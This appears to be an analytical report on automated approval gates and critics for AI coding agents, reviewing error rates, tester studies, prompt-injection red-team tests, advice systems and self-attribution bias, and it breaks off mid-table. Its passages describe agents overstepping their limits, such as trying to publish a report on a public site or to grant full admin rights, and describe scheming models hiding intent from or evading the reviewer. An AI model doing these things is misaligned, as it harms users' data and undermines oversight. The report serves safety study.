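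OpenAI measured recall on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer allowed nearly one in ten of the overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Anthropic's reported 17% for auto mode came from real incidents, so the two rates aren't comparable. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so the uncertainty in OpenAI's rate is unknown.

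The 99.3% recall on prompt injection covers attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Some of the misses may therefore be disagreements over the labels.

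MonitoringBench counts a run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it, which is easier than refusing the right one. With a 0.9% chance of a false alarm on each request, a run of 20 harmless requests would have about a 17% chance of at least one refusal.

### Limits that OpenAI states

People and AI systems trying to defeat Auto-review found ways to mislead it into approving commands that the user hadn't authorised. OpenAI is working on these cases but doesn't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic security guarantees.

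Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing triggers a review. They recommend other safeguards, including monitoring the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that the reviewer doesn't see.

For some commands, users may not want to rely on a model's judgment at all. Releasebot's notes for early November mention command rules that require fresh approval from a person.

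## Automated approval tested against people and outside attackers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. The gate's error rates, published at launch in March, didn't show whether a person would do better. With the August change, Anthropic published an experiment on paid testers, a comparison of real sessions, and two tests by outside companies. In October it announced that the default would extend to most Claude apps, although this evidence covers only Claude Code.

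Whether the change makes users safer depends on what they would do without auto mode. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules for allowing shell commands, and most of those rules let through almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so auto mode would add review where there was none.

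### One dangerous command per tester

A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode judged the same commands.

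| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% Wilson interval about 12% to 16%), and the gate caught 89% (about 87% to 91%). With this many testers, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the gate allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the gate's. The commands that got past the gate therefore seem to have been harder for people too. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used, and a few difficult ones shown to many testers could produce the same pattern.

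The study includes no false-positive rate for either side, and a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably didn't do well simply by refusing a lot, since its false-positive rate was 0.4% at launch, but a full comparison would also have counted the harmless commands each side blocked.

The planted commands were also a fairly easy test for the gate. A command swapped into a prompt probably had little to do with the tester's task, so nothing the tester had said could be read as consent to it. A gate can catch 89% of plainly dangerous commands and still do badly on ambiguous requests, as it did in the tests by Ji and colleagues.

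### Fatigue and careful reviewers

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated gate's block rate stayed about the same throughout. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue among the testers.

Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than those who read each one. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random position.

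The testers had little reason to be careful, since they had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe to damage. Developers working on a company's live database have much more to lose and usually know the system better. But the testers may have been more attentive than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

The average also doesn't show how much individual reviewers differ. It could mean that every tester had about a 13.6% chance of noticing a dangerous command, which would make manual review nearly useless for everyone. But the result would be about the same if 15% of testers caught nine dangerous commands in ten, about as many as the gate, and the rest caught none. Each tester was given only one command, so the results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

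Some evidence suggests that people review plans more actively than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are presumably about the design of the work and not its safety, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. It does suggest that users still read some of what the agent shows them.

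The study is therefore good evidence about people who approve routine prompts in an unfamiliar project, but it provides no estimate for a developer who checks every command on a production system. Anthropic still advises manual review for production systems.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant leaking a company's entire source code.

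Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% included harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* described manual approval as more than twice as likely "to result in" such harm. That wording implies that the approval method caused the difference, which this comparison can't establish.

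The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

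Users also chose their own mode, and some choose according to risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. If many users behave like the Gusto engineer, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

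A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the mode makes no difference, and serious unrequested harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions involving production systems and 1% of the others. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions involve production systems, the overall rates would be 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode.

Other differences could favour manual approval. People who switch to it for dangerous work probably read the prompts more closely than most. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default, so auto mode sessions may also contain more actions, which would give them more chances to go wrong. The published figures don't show how far these effects cancel out.

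Some actions in the manual sessions may never have reached a person. In manual mode, a user's own rules, including the broad ones that auto mode suspends, can let commands through without a prompt. If Anthropic counted the harm from such commands against manual approval, the comparison reflects both how people have set up Claude Code and how well they judge commands. It's still useful for choosing a default, because the new default replaces manual mode as people actually use it.

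### What the grading model could get wrong

If the grading model made the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, those mistakes probably made the gap look smaller than it was. For example, if the model wrongly found serious harm in 2% of the harmless sessions in each group and missed no real cases, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, and auto mode's relative advantage would be much larger than in the published figures.

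Mistakes that affect one group more are a bigger problem, and the second scale could easily produce them. The grader, like the gate, has to interpret the user's words to judge whether the user asked for an action. If the gate again accepted "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, a grader with the same tendency would record the force-push as requested, and the auto mode figure would omit the harm. The grader would make this mistake in manual sessions too, but the actions there haven't already passed a gate that makes the same mistake. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model, so it is unclear how likely this is.

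People could test for the problem by grading a sample of sessions from each mode without knowing which mode each session came from. Anthropic has since recommended validating AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The August announcement includes neither human validation nor statistical uncertainty for this comparison.

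Randomly assigning users to a mode would prevent their own choice of mode from biasing the comparison. The change of default is a weaker substitute, because many users will now be in auto mode without having chosen it. Comparing similar accounts shortly before and after August 14 would reduce the effect of people matching the mode to the task, but Anthropic's updates to its models and the gate could also affect the results.

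### Apollo Research's attacks on the gate

Anthropic arranged both outside tests and published the results itself. In the first, a two-week pilot, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Its three datasets covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Because the attacks were already in the records, the result mostly reflects the gate, not the agent's ability to resist manipulation.

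Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic changed the gate. Apollo then tested the new version on a set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the unseen set is better evidence because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the attacks it had been shown. If the gate had originally missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, it would now miss about 6 of those 12, plus about 2 of the 88 it used to catch. That total, roughly 8 in 100, is still a clear improvement.

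Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic doesn't say whether the changes also made the gate block acceptable actions more often. Greater strictness alone could have caught more attacks, so the improvement doesn't show that the gate got better at telling good actions from bad ones.

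### The context Anthropic added

Anthropic says it strengthened the gate mainly by giving it more context about the environment it protects. It added the following:

- whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted
- the current state of the repository, before a command that could discard unsaved work
- explicit rules on where the agent may access and share secrets and other confidential information

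An incident inside Anthropic shows why the destination matters. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The second attempt could have looked like an ordinary retry if auto mode had lacked the information that the site was public.

Other mistakes are visible from the user's request and the tool call alone. In another incident, a user asked for read-only billing access and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

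Anthropic originally chose to show the gate very little, and the additions suggest that the gate lacked facts it needed. However, Anthropic changed the rules at the same time and doesn't report how much each change helped. The original concern about persuasion and prompt injection still applies to free text, but it is a weak reason to withhold short facts that the software has checked itself.

Such facts help only if they are correct, and the announcement doesn't explain how the gate determines whether a destination is public. Developers must also anticipate which facts will matter. Someone at Anthropic had to realise that the gate needed information about unsaved work before a reset, but the facts in the August list would not identify the owner of job "abc123".

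### 720 attempts at prompt injection

For the second outside test, Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test complete systems, so an attack succeeded only if it got past both the agent and any safeguards around it. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which it had withheld from Anthropic, 10 times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

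Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions as of July 17, 2026. It ran both products with their approval systems on, and also in modes that skip approval.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without automated approval | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

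Most of the difference between the products comes from the agent models. Even without auto mode, the Claude models were much harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol was with Auto-review. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, their 0.09% attack success rate without auto mode is about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode could prevent at most those two, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well auto mode's gate would protect an agent that had been fooled.

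The Codex results are more informative about a gate. They correspond to 137 successful attacks without Auto-review and 42 with it, a reduction of about 69%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 99.3% recall that OpenAI reported on its own prompt injection cases. OpenAI counted only cases that the reviewer judged, while some of the 42 attacks may never have reached Auto-review, which sees only requests that cross a boundary.

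The test didn't obviously favour either product. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which isn't among the models in the results. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. Both products used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. The OpenAI model was more vulnerable on browser tasks, where those protections might have helped. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which could change the results.

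If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at about 0.4%. But they consisted of 72 scenarios repeated 10 times each, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If the repeats added no information, the limit would be about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like these, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting an attack until it worked against the current system.

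Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He noted that the gate still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on any verdict. In a later post, Willison (2026) reported that a security researcher had published a successful attack on auto mode that month.

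In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

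## What happens when an evaluator's warnings and advice reach the agent

A gate's error rates measure how often it wrongly allows or blocks an action, but not what the agent does next. A correct warning can fail to help if the agent responds badly to it, and a mistaken one can lead the agent to abandon work that was going well. Most experiments on this question use critics that predict whether the agent will fail its task, so the experiments measure task success, and only a few also measure safety.

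### An accurate critic that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 0.6-billion-parameter critic to read an agent's run so far and predict whether the task would end in failure. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software intervened with either a rollback or a warning, up to three times per task. A rollback undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. A warning left the action in place but added a message that it might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider.

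The experiments covered three agents on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GAIA has varied assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores. Each of the two interventions was tested with the critic's raw probabilities and again with probabilities adjusted for overconfidence. The table gives the range across these four versions.

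| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
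| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points even under its best version, while GLM-4.7 lost nothing under its best version. No version beat the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, where the agents usually failed anyway, Qwen-3-8B gained up to 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat that gain as evidence of the effect's direction but not its size, because it is close to the smallest effect their test could detect.

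One HotPotQA question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. The agent's first answer, "gweilo", was correct. After three interventions, it gave the term in Chinese characters, which didn't match the expected answer. In another case, the agent had the answer but searched for it and ran out of steps without submitting anything. The share of MiniMax runs on HotPotQA that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. According to Vasudev and colleagues, every loss on this benchmark came from a task the agent would otherwise have solved within its first two steps.

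A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can do this much damage because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank cases. Before the adjustment for overconfidence, the critic triggered 2.4 to 2.8 interventions per task, close to the cap of three. The AUROC also comes from only 21 held-out tasks from HotPotQA and GAIA. It may be high partly because the critic could tell which tasks came from the harder benchmark, which doesn't help it decide when to interrupt an agent within one benchmark.

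### Changing the critic and the wording

Vasudev and colleagues also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, in four configurations. Their AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, so none beat the small critic, probably because the training data covered too few kinds of task. They used these larger critics only to predict, not to intervene. To estimate what a perfect critic could achieve on HotPotQA, they counted only the interventions on runs that would have failed without one. Success then rose by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points.

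Much of the harm seems to come from the interruptions themselves. In one comparison using rollback on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of tasks with no interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with equally frequent random ones. Raising the critic's threshold to 70% brought success to 54%, and a crude rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step brought it to 53%.

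The effect of the warning's wording depended on the agent. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen-3-8B from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unassisted 57.0%, but lowered MiniMax-M2.1 from 36.7% to 24.7%. The explanation may have added little knowledge, since it came from the same model that had chosen the action.

With the text of the warning removed, GLM-4.7 scored 2.3 points lower and Qwen-3-8B scored 2.3 points higher. Qwen-3-8B was still 5 points below its unassisted score, though a warning with no text should presumably have no effect. Differences of a few points in these tests may therefore be noise.

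### When an intervention pays off

Vasudev and colleagues compare the same tasks with and without the critic. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B had these results:

| | Failed with critic | Succeeded with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Failed without critic | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeded without critic | 11 | 47 |

The critic rescued 7 tasks and spoiled 11, so success fell by 4 points. To put this in general terms, let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of those failures that become successes. Let d be the disruption rate, the share of would-be successes that become failures. Interventions add p·r to the success rate and take away (1 − p)·d, so

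change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r > d − p·d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, so an intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d).

In the table, p is 42%, r is 7/42 or about 17%, and d is 11/58 or about 19%. The threshold is about 53%, so this agent didn't fail often enough for the interventions to help.

By contrast, the formula predicts a gain on the household tasks. In a pilot on 50 of them, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, with a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. That failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. Out of 100 such tasks, the critic would rescue about 11 of the 89 failures and spoil about 6 of the 11 successes. Interventions would help overall because there are so few successes to spoil.

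A pilot this small gives only a rough threshold. Its figures are consistent with 16 successes in 150 runs (three per task), where the interventions spoiled 9 of those successes. The 95% Wilson interval for 9 out of 16 is about 33% to 77%, which would put the threshold anywhere from 73% to 87% even if the recovery rate were exactly 12%.

Some recoveries and disruptions also happen by chance, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Picking the better of two runs raised Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%, which implies that the two runs gave different results on about 22 tasks in 100, with each run succeeding on about 11 that the other failed. The 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions may include many chance changes like these. A developer running a pilot should also repeat the runs without the critic to see how many results change anyway.

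The formula is only arithmetic, so it holds for any kind of intervention, but the rates have to come from the agent and tasks in question. Vasudev and colleagues also give pooled rates for HotPotQA and GAIA, but these conflict with their main results. They list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7, although its success rate didn't rise on either benchmark.

### Notes that an evaluator checks first

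In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a critic for long coding tasks that writes detailed advice but can also stay silent. It reviews the run every few turns, and also when the agent repeats itself, hits errors or says it has finished. If it finds a problem, it writes a note in which it cites the evidence, asks for the smallest fix and states how to tell that the problem is gone. Only one note can be open at a time.

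In Opera, the critic writes its notes freely. Fixed filters then discard some of them, such as recent repeats. Each remaining note goes to a separate call of the critic's model, which accepts or rejects it but can't rewrite it. If the critic crashes, the agent carries on without advice. Failing open makes sense here because the critic isn't responsible for stopping dangerous actions.

In one case, an agent ran eight searches that found nothing because its search program didn't support one of the options in the command, and the agent had suppressed the error message. The critic's note included a working command. The agent ran it word for word, found the right file and completed the task, which it had failed in all three runs without the critic. Such advice can be very useful, but it can also let the critic take over much of the agent's planning.

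With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, the shares of tasks solved were:

| Benchmark | No critic | Notes without audits | Notes with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (113 tasks) | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

Here "audits" covers both the verdict on each note and a second check before the software closes a note as resolved. Mei and colleagues removed both at once, so the table doesn't show how much the verdicts alone contributed. On SWE-Bench Pro, the one-point difference is well within the variation between runs.

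The largest gains among the four agents were 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro and 8.9 on DeepSWE. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, had the first two gains but solved no DeepSWE tasks with or without a critic.

A model can also be a useful critic of itself. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points from their own advice. Mei and colleagues suggest that the reviews help a model apply knowledge it has but fails to use. However, the reviews take extra computation, and the unassisted agents weren't given an equal amount. Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from its own advice on the two benchmarks where it could solve any tasks, compared with at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Only about a third of the notes that models proposed for themselves reached the agent, mostly because the models kept raising new problems while an earlier note was still open.

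Mei and colleagues also found that notes sometimes disrupted agents. In their tests, the stronger agents turned more failures into successes after receiving notes, but they also failed more often at tasks they would otherwise have solved. This may be because stronger agents act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is right.

Several differences could explain why Opera's notes helped while the earlier warnings did harm. The notes described a particular fault, the agents were mostly more capable than the earlier ones, and the critic was often stronger than the agent. Opera's critic also let the agent continue after most reviews. Opera's filters can't be the whole explanation, because four other critics that Mei and colleagues adapted for comparison also beat the unassisted agent on all three benchmarks.

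### Naming the fault

A gate can return more than "block" without writing advice. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) tested this on agents that invent details the user never gave. For example, a user asks for a flight to Sydney, and the agent books one for a date it made up. The detector is a small add-on to the agent's own model. It labels each tool call as acceptable, as using the wrong tool, or as containing an invented parameter, which it names.

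In one condition, the agent learned only that the software had blocked the call because of a hallucination. In the other, the message also named the invented parameter. The detector was the same in both. These are the results on 500 tasks similar to the training data, with Qwen3-4B as the agent:

| | No gate | Generic message | Parameter named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed parameters that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
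| Required parameters that the agent supplied | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Acceptable calls blocked | n/a | 9.4% | 2.9% |

With the generic message, the agent made fewer mistakes but got less of the work done. A message that named the parameter kept the improvement in accuracy and restored nearly all of the lost work. The agent recovered after 37.0% of blocks when the message named the parameter, compared with 23.9% when it was generic. With the generic message, the agent often guessed another value for the same parameter or changed a different one.

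The false-positive rate fell even though the detector hadn't changed, probably because agents that were told what was wrong went on to make different calls, which the detector judged more accurately. The advantage was smaller on 200 tasks with unfamiliar tools, where the false-positive rate was 13.2% with the specific message and 15.9% with the generic one.

The specific message carries very little information. Suppose the flight tool has three parameters and the detector identifies at most one. The detector then has only five possible answers, which carry at most about 2.3 bits, so a developer can read every message in advance. The message identifies the date as the problem without proposing another, and the agent can work out that it should ask the user.

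An agent trying to get around the gate could also use the parameter's name to make the invented value look as if it came from the user. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh didn't test such an agent. Their users were simulated, and about 30% of the executed parameters were wrong even with the specific message.

### Keeping hidden answers out of advice

An evaluator sometimes has information that the agent must not get, such as the correct answer to a test question. If it passes this on, the agent's score no longer measures the agent's ability. Mei and colleagues use a filter that discards notes referring to hidden tests or other evaluation material. When Claude was the critic, the filter discarded notes mainly for this reason. Opera's critic reads only what the agent sends to its own model, so Claude couldn't see the tests. It was presumably guessing how the work would be graded or recalling something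 from training, and the agent couldn't check the claim in either case.

Some critics have the answer. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) examines "teacher" models that guide a student model, in some conditions with access to the full solution. Another model judged whether the teachers' replies gave away confidential information that made the problem trivial, and found leaks in at most 5% of replies for any teacher. At a rate of 5%, the chance of at least one leak in ten independent replies is about 40%.

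A fixed list of advice prevents the critic from writing an answer into its reply. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) builds such a list from an agent's past failures:

1. A model describes what went wrong in each failed training task, and Koyluoglu groups the descriptions into general directives. No directive may contain a name, date, period or value.
2. A teacher model, which sees the correct answers and the agent's runs, picks the directives that would have helped on each task.
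3. A small advisor model learns to make the same picks from the task alone.
4. When the agent gets a new task, the advisor picks directives, and the software adds their fixed wording to the agent's prompt.

The list for financial research has 103 directives. One is to say when a company doesn't disclose a figure, rather than leave a blank or imply that the figure is zero. A commercial research agent met 56.6% of the grading criteria on 220 public questions with the advisor, up from 52.9% without it. In a separate test with the teacher's own advice, removing the directives eliminated the entire gain.

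The choice of directive can still hint at the answer. If a teacher picks the directive about undisclosed figures, the agent can easily guess that the company doesn't publish the number. Four picks from a list of 103 can carry about 22 bits of information. These hints don't matter once Koyluoglu's system is in use, because the advisor has never seen the answer to the new task, but they would matter with a critic that could see the answer while the agent was working.

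General directives can also be too vague for a weak agent. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, telling a small agent to inspect and click every required option didn't help, but telling it to click the size button labelled "x-large" did. Such specific instructions raised its score by 8.9 points in a validation test. Filling in "x-large" didn't leak anything because the software could take the size from the shopper's request. With the full trained advisor, the share of perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%.

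Some sensible-sounding directives made the agent perform worse. Advice on how to phrase searches lowered the WebShop score by 5.45 points. A reminder to verify the product type and price lowered it by 1.85 points, because the agent began to reject suitable products and search again. A developer who has checked a fixed list of directives for leaks still has to test whether each one helps.

Koyluoglu's advisor gives advice before the agent starts work, but a gate could use the same method after a refusal. In the branch example, the list might include "ask the user which items they mean" and "check who owns each item before deleting it". The gate could then help the agent without being able to write a command for it.

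### Screening prepared suggestions

Good advice can reach an agent at the wrong time. For example, reminding a shopping agent to choose a colour is pointless once it has chosen one. *Synapse-Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier to judge whether prepared suggestions suit the current state of the task.

When the agent hits an error, repeats itself or seems to have missed a requirement, fixed rules shortlist up to five suggestions. The classifier estimates how likely each one is to be helpful, irrelevant or harmful. After an error or a stall, a suggestion passes only if its probability of being helpful is above 90%. The software ranks those that pass mainly by the probability of "helpful" minus the probability of "harmful", and sends at most one per step. It also limits the total length of advice per task and must wait before repeating a suggestion.

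Across 1,308 attempts at programming and shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 270 times with this system and 208 times without help. It succeeded 256 times with the system in *Sentry* (2026), which has a language model write a diagnosis before it retrieves advice. The two systems differ by only 14 successes, but the classifier has a clearer advantage in speed, roughly halving the time spent choosing and checking advice.

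On the programming tasks, the suggestions the classifier accepted were only somewhat more likely to be helpful than the candidates as a whole. Of the 50 it accepted, 47 (94%) were helpful, compared with 65 of all 76 candidates (86%). It let through 3 of the 11 unhelpful ones, including one labelled harmful. It did better on the shopping tasks, where it let through only 2 of 29.

Those labels were a larger model's judgments of the situation. Huang and colleagues didn't test each suggestion by running the agent with and without it, so the 94% measures agreement with that model. Simple keyword matching had slightly higher average scores than the classifier on both benchmarks (51.0 against 49.8 and 56.9 against 56.4), but the classifier used 6% to 11% fewer input tokens. The results therefore support using the classifier to save computation, but not to improve the agent's work.

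The content of the suggestions mattered more. In a development test on the programming tasks, adding concrete facts about the interface to short general principles raised successes from 31 to 46. This agrees with the results from WebShop and from the gate that named the invented parameter.

### Task success and safety

A critic that only gives advice can help an agent finish more tasks without making it safer, while a gate that blocks risky actions can be worth having even if the agent finishes fewer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. A model predicted the consequences of each proposed action. In the advice condition, the agent could consult the prediction but was free to ignore it. In the gate condition, the software blocked actions with risky predicted consequences, and the agent had to revise them. The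 table gives scores out of 100 on digital office-type workflows.

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
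| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety score of all four agents, while advice raised two scores slightly and lowered the other two. Agents that consulted a prediction changed their action about nine times in ten, but the change seldom made the action safer. The gate also lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's task completion by 8 points and used about six times as many tokens as running the agent alone.

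The gate did less well in simulated household tasks. It raised the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed safely from 20% to 33%, but lowered it for the other three agents. Zhao and colleagues also found that safety gains sometimes persisted when they corrupted the content of the predictions, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and think again. Agents in the gate condition also saw the predictions, so the experiment shows what enforcement adds to advice but doesn't test a gate that gives no explanation.

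The strongest safety argument for feedback comes from prompt injection, where the user's legitimate task remains after the gate has stopped the attacker's step. If the software ends the whole run, the user loses that task too. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead returns the gate's assessment to the agent and lets it continue. This cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and the agents completed about 10% more of their legitimate work while under attack.

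Counting benefits and harms separately shows trade-offs that a single success rate would mostly hide. Reviewers for *AgentGuard* (2026), a system of guardrails for coding agents, compared runs with and without it. They found that it prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and introduced one in 7. The agent left some legitimate work undone in 55 runs, including 29 of those 129.

Existing gates differ in how much information they give the agent after blocking an action. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) sends a standard request to reflect and hides its reasoning. *OSGuard*'s (2026) guard sends a short explanation and allows a fixed number of revised attempts. Codex's reviewer sends a written rationale.

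The experiments support having the software enforce the verdict, whatever else the agent receives, because agents often change their actions after advice without making them safer. They also support telling the agent what was wrong instead of only refusing, at least when the agent is trying to do what the user wants. A gate can usually do this by choosing from a fixed list of faults. For the branch deletion, it could return "block", the rule on remote deletions and the parameter that holds the branch names. An honest agent could then ask the user which branches to delete. Free-text advice has produced large gains in coding, but mostly when the critic was stronger than the agent, and the tests measured whether the code worked.

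## The same action judged as one's own and as someone else's

The easiest way to check an agent's action is to ask the agent about it. The conversation already contains the task and the action, so the software only has to add a question. Khullar and colleagues tested how reliable these answers are. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same action as someone else's. They call this self-attribution bias. It differs from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over equally good ones, because the action stays the same and only its presentation changes.

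### Three prompts for one patch

Suppose a function crashes when it receives an empty list, and a model has written a patch that makes it return zero instead. The experiment's prompts ask for a rating of that patch in three ways:

| Format | Where the patch appears | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|
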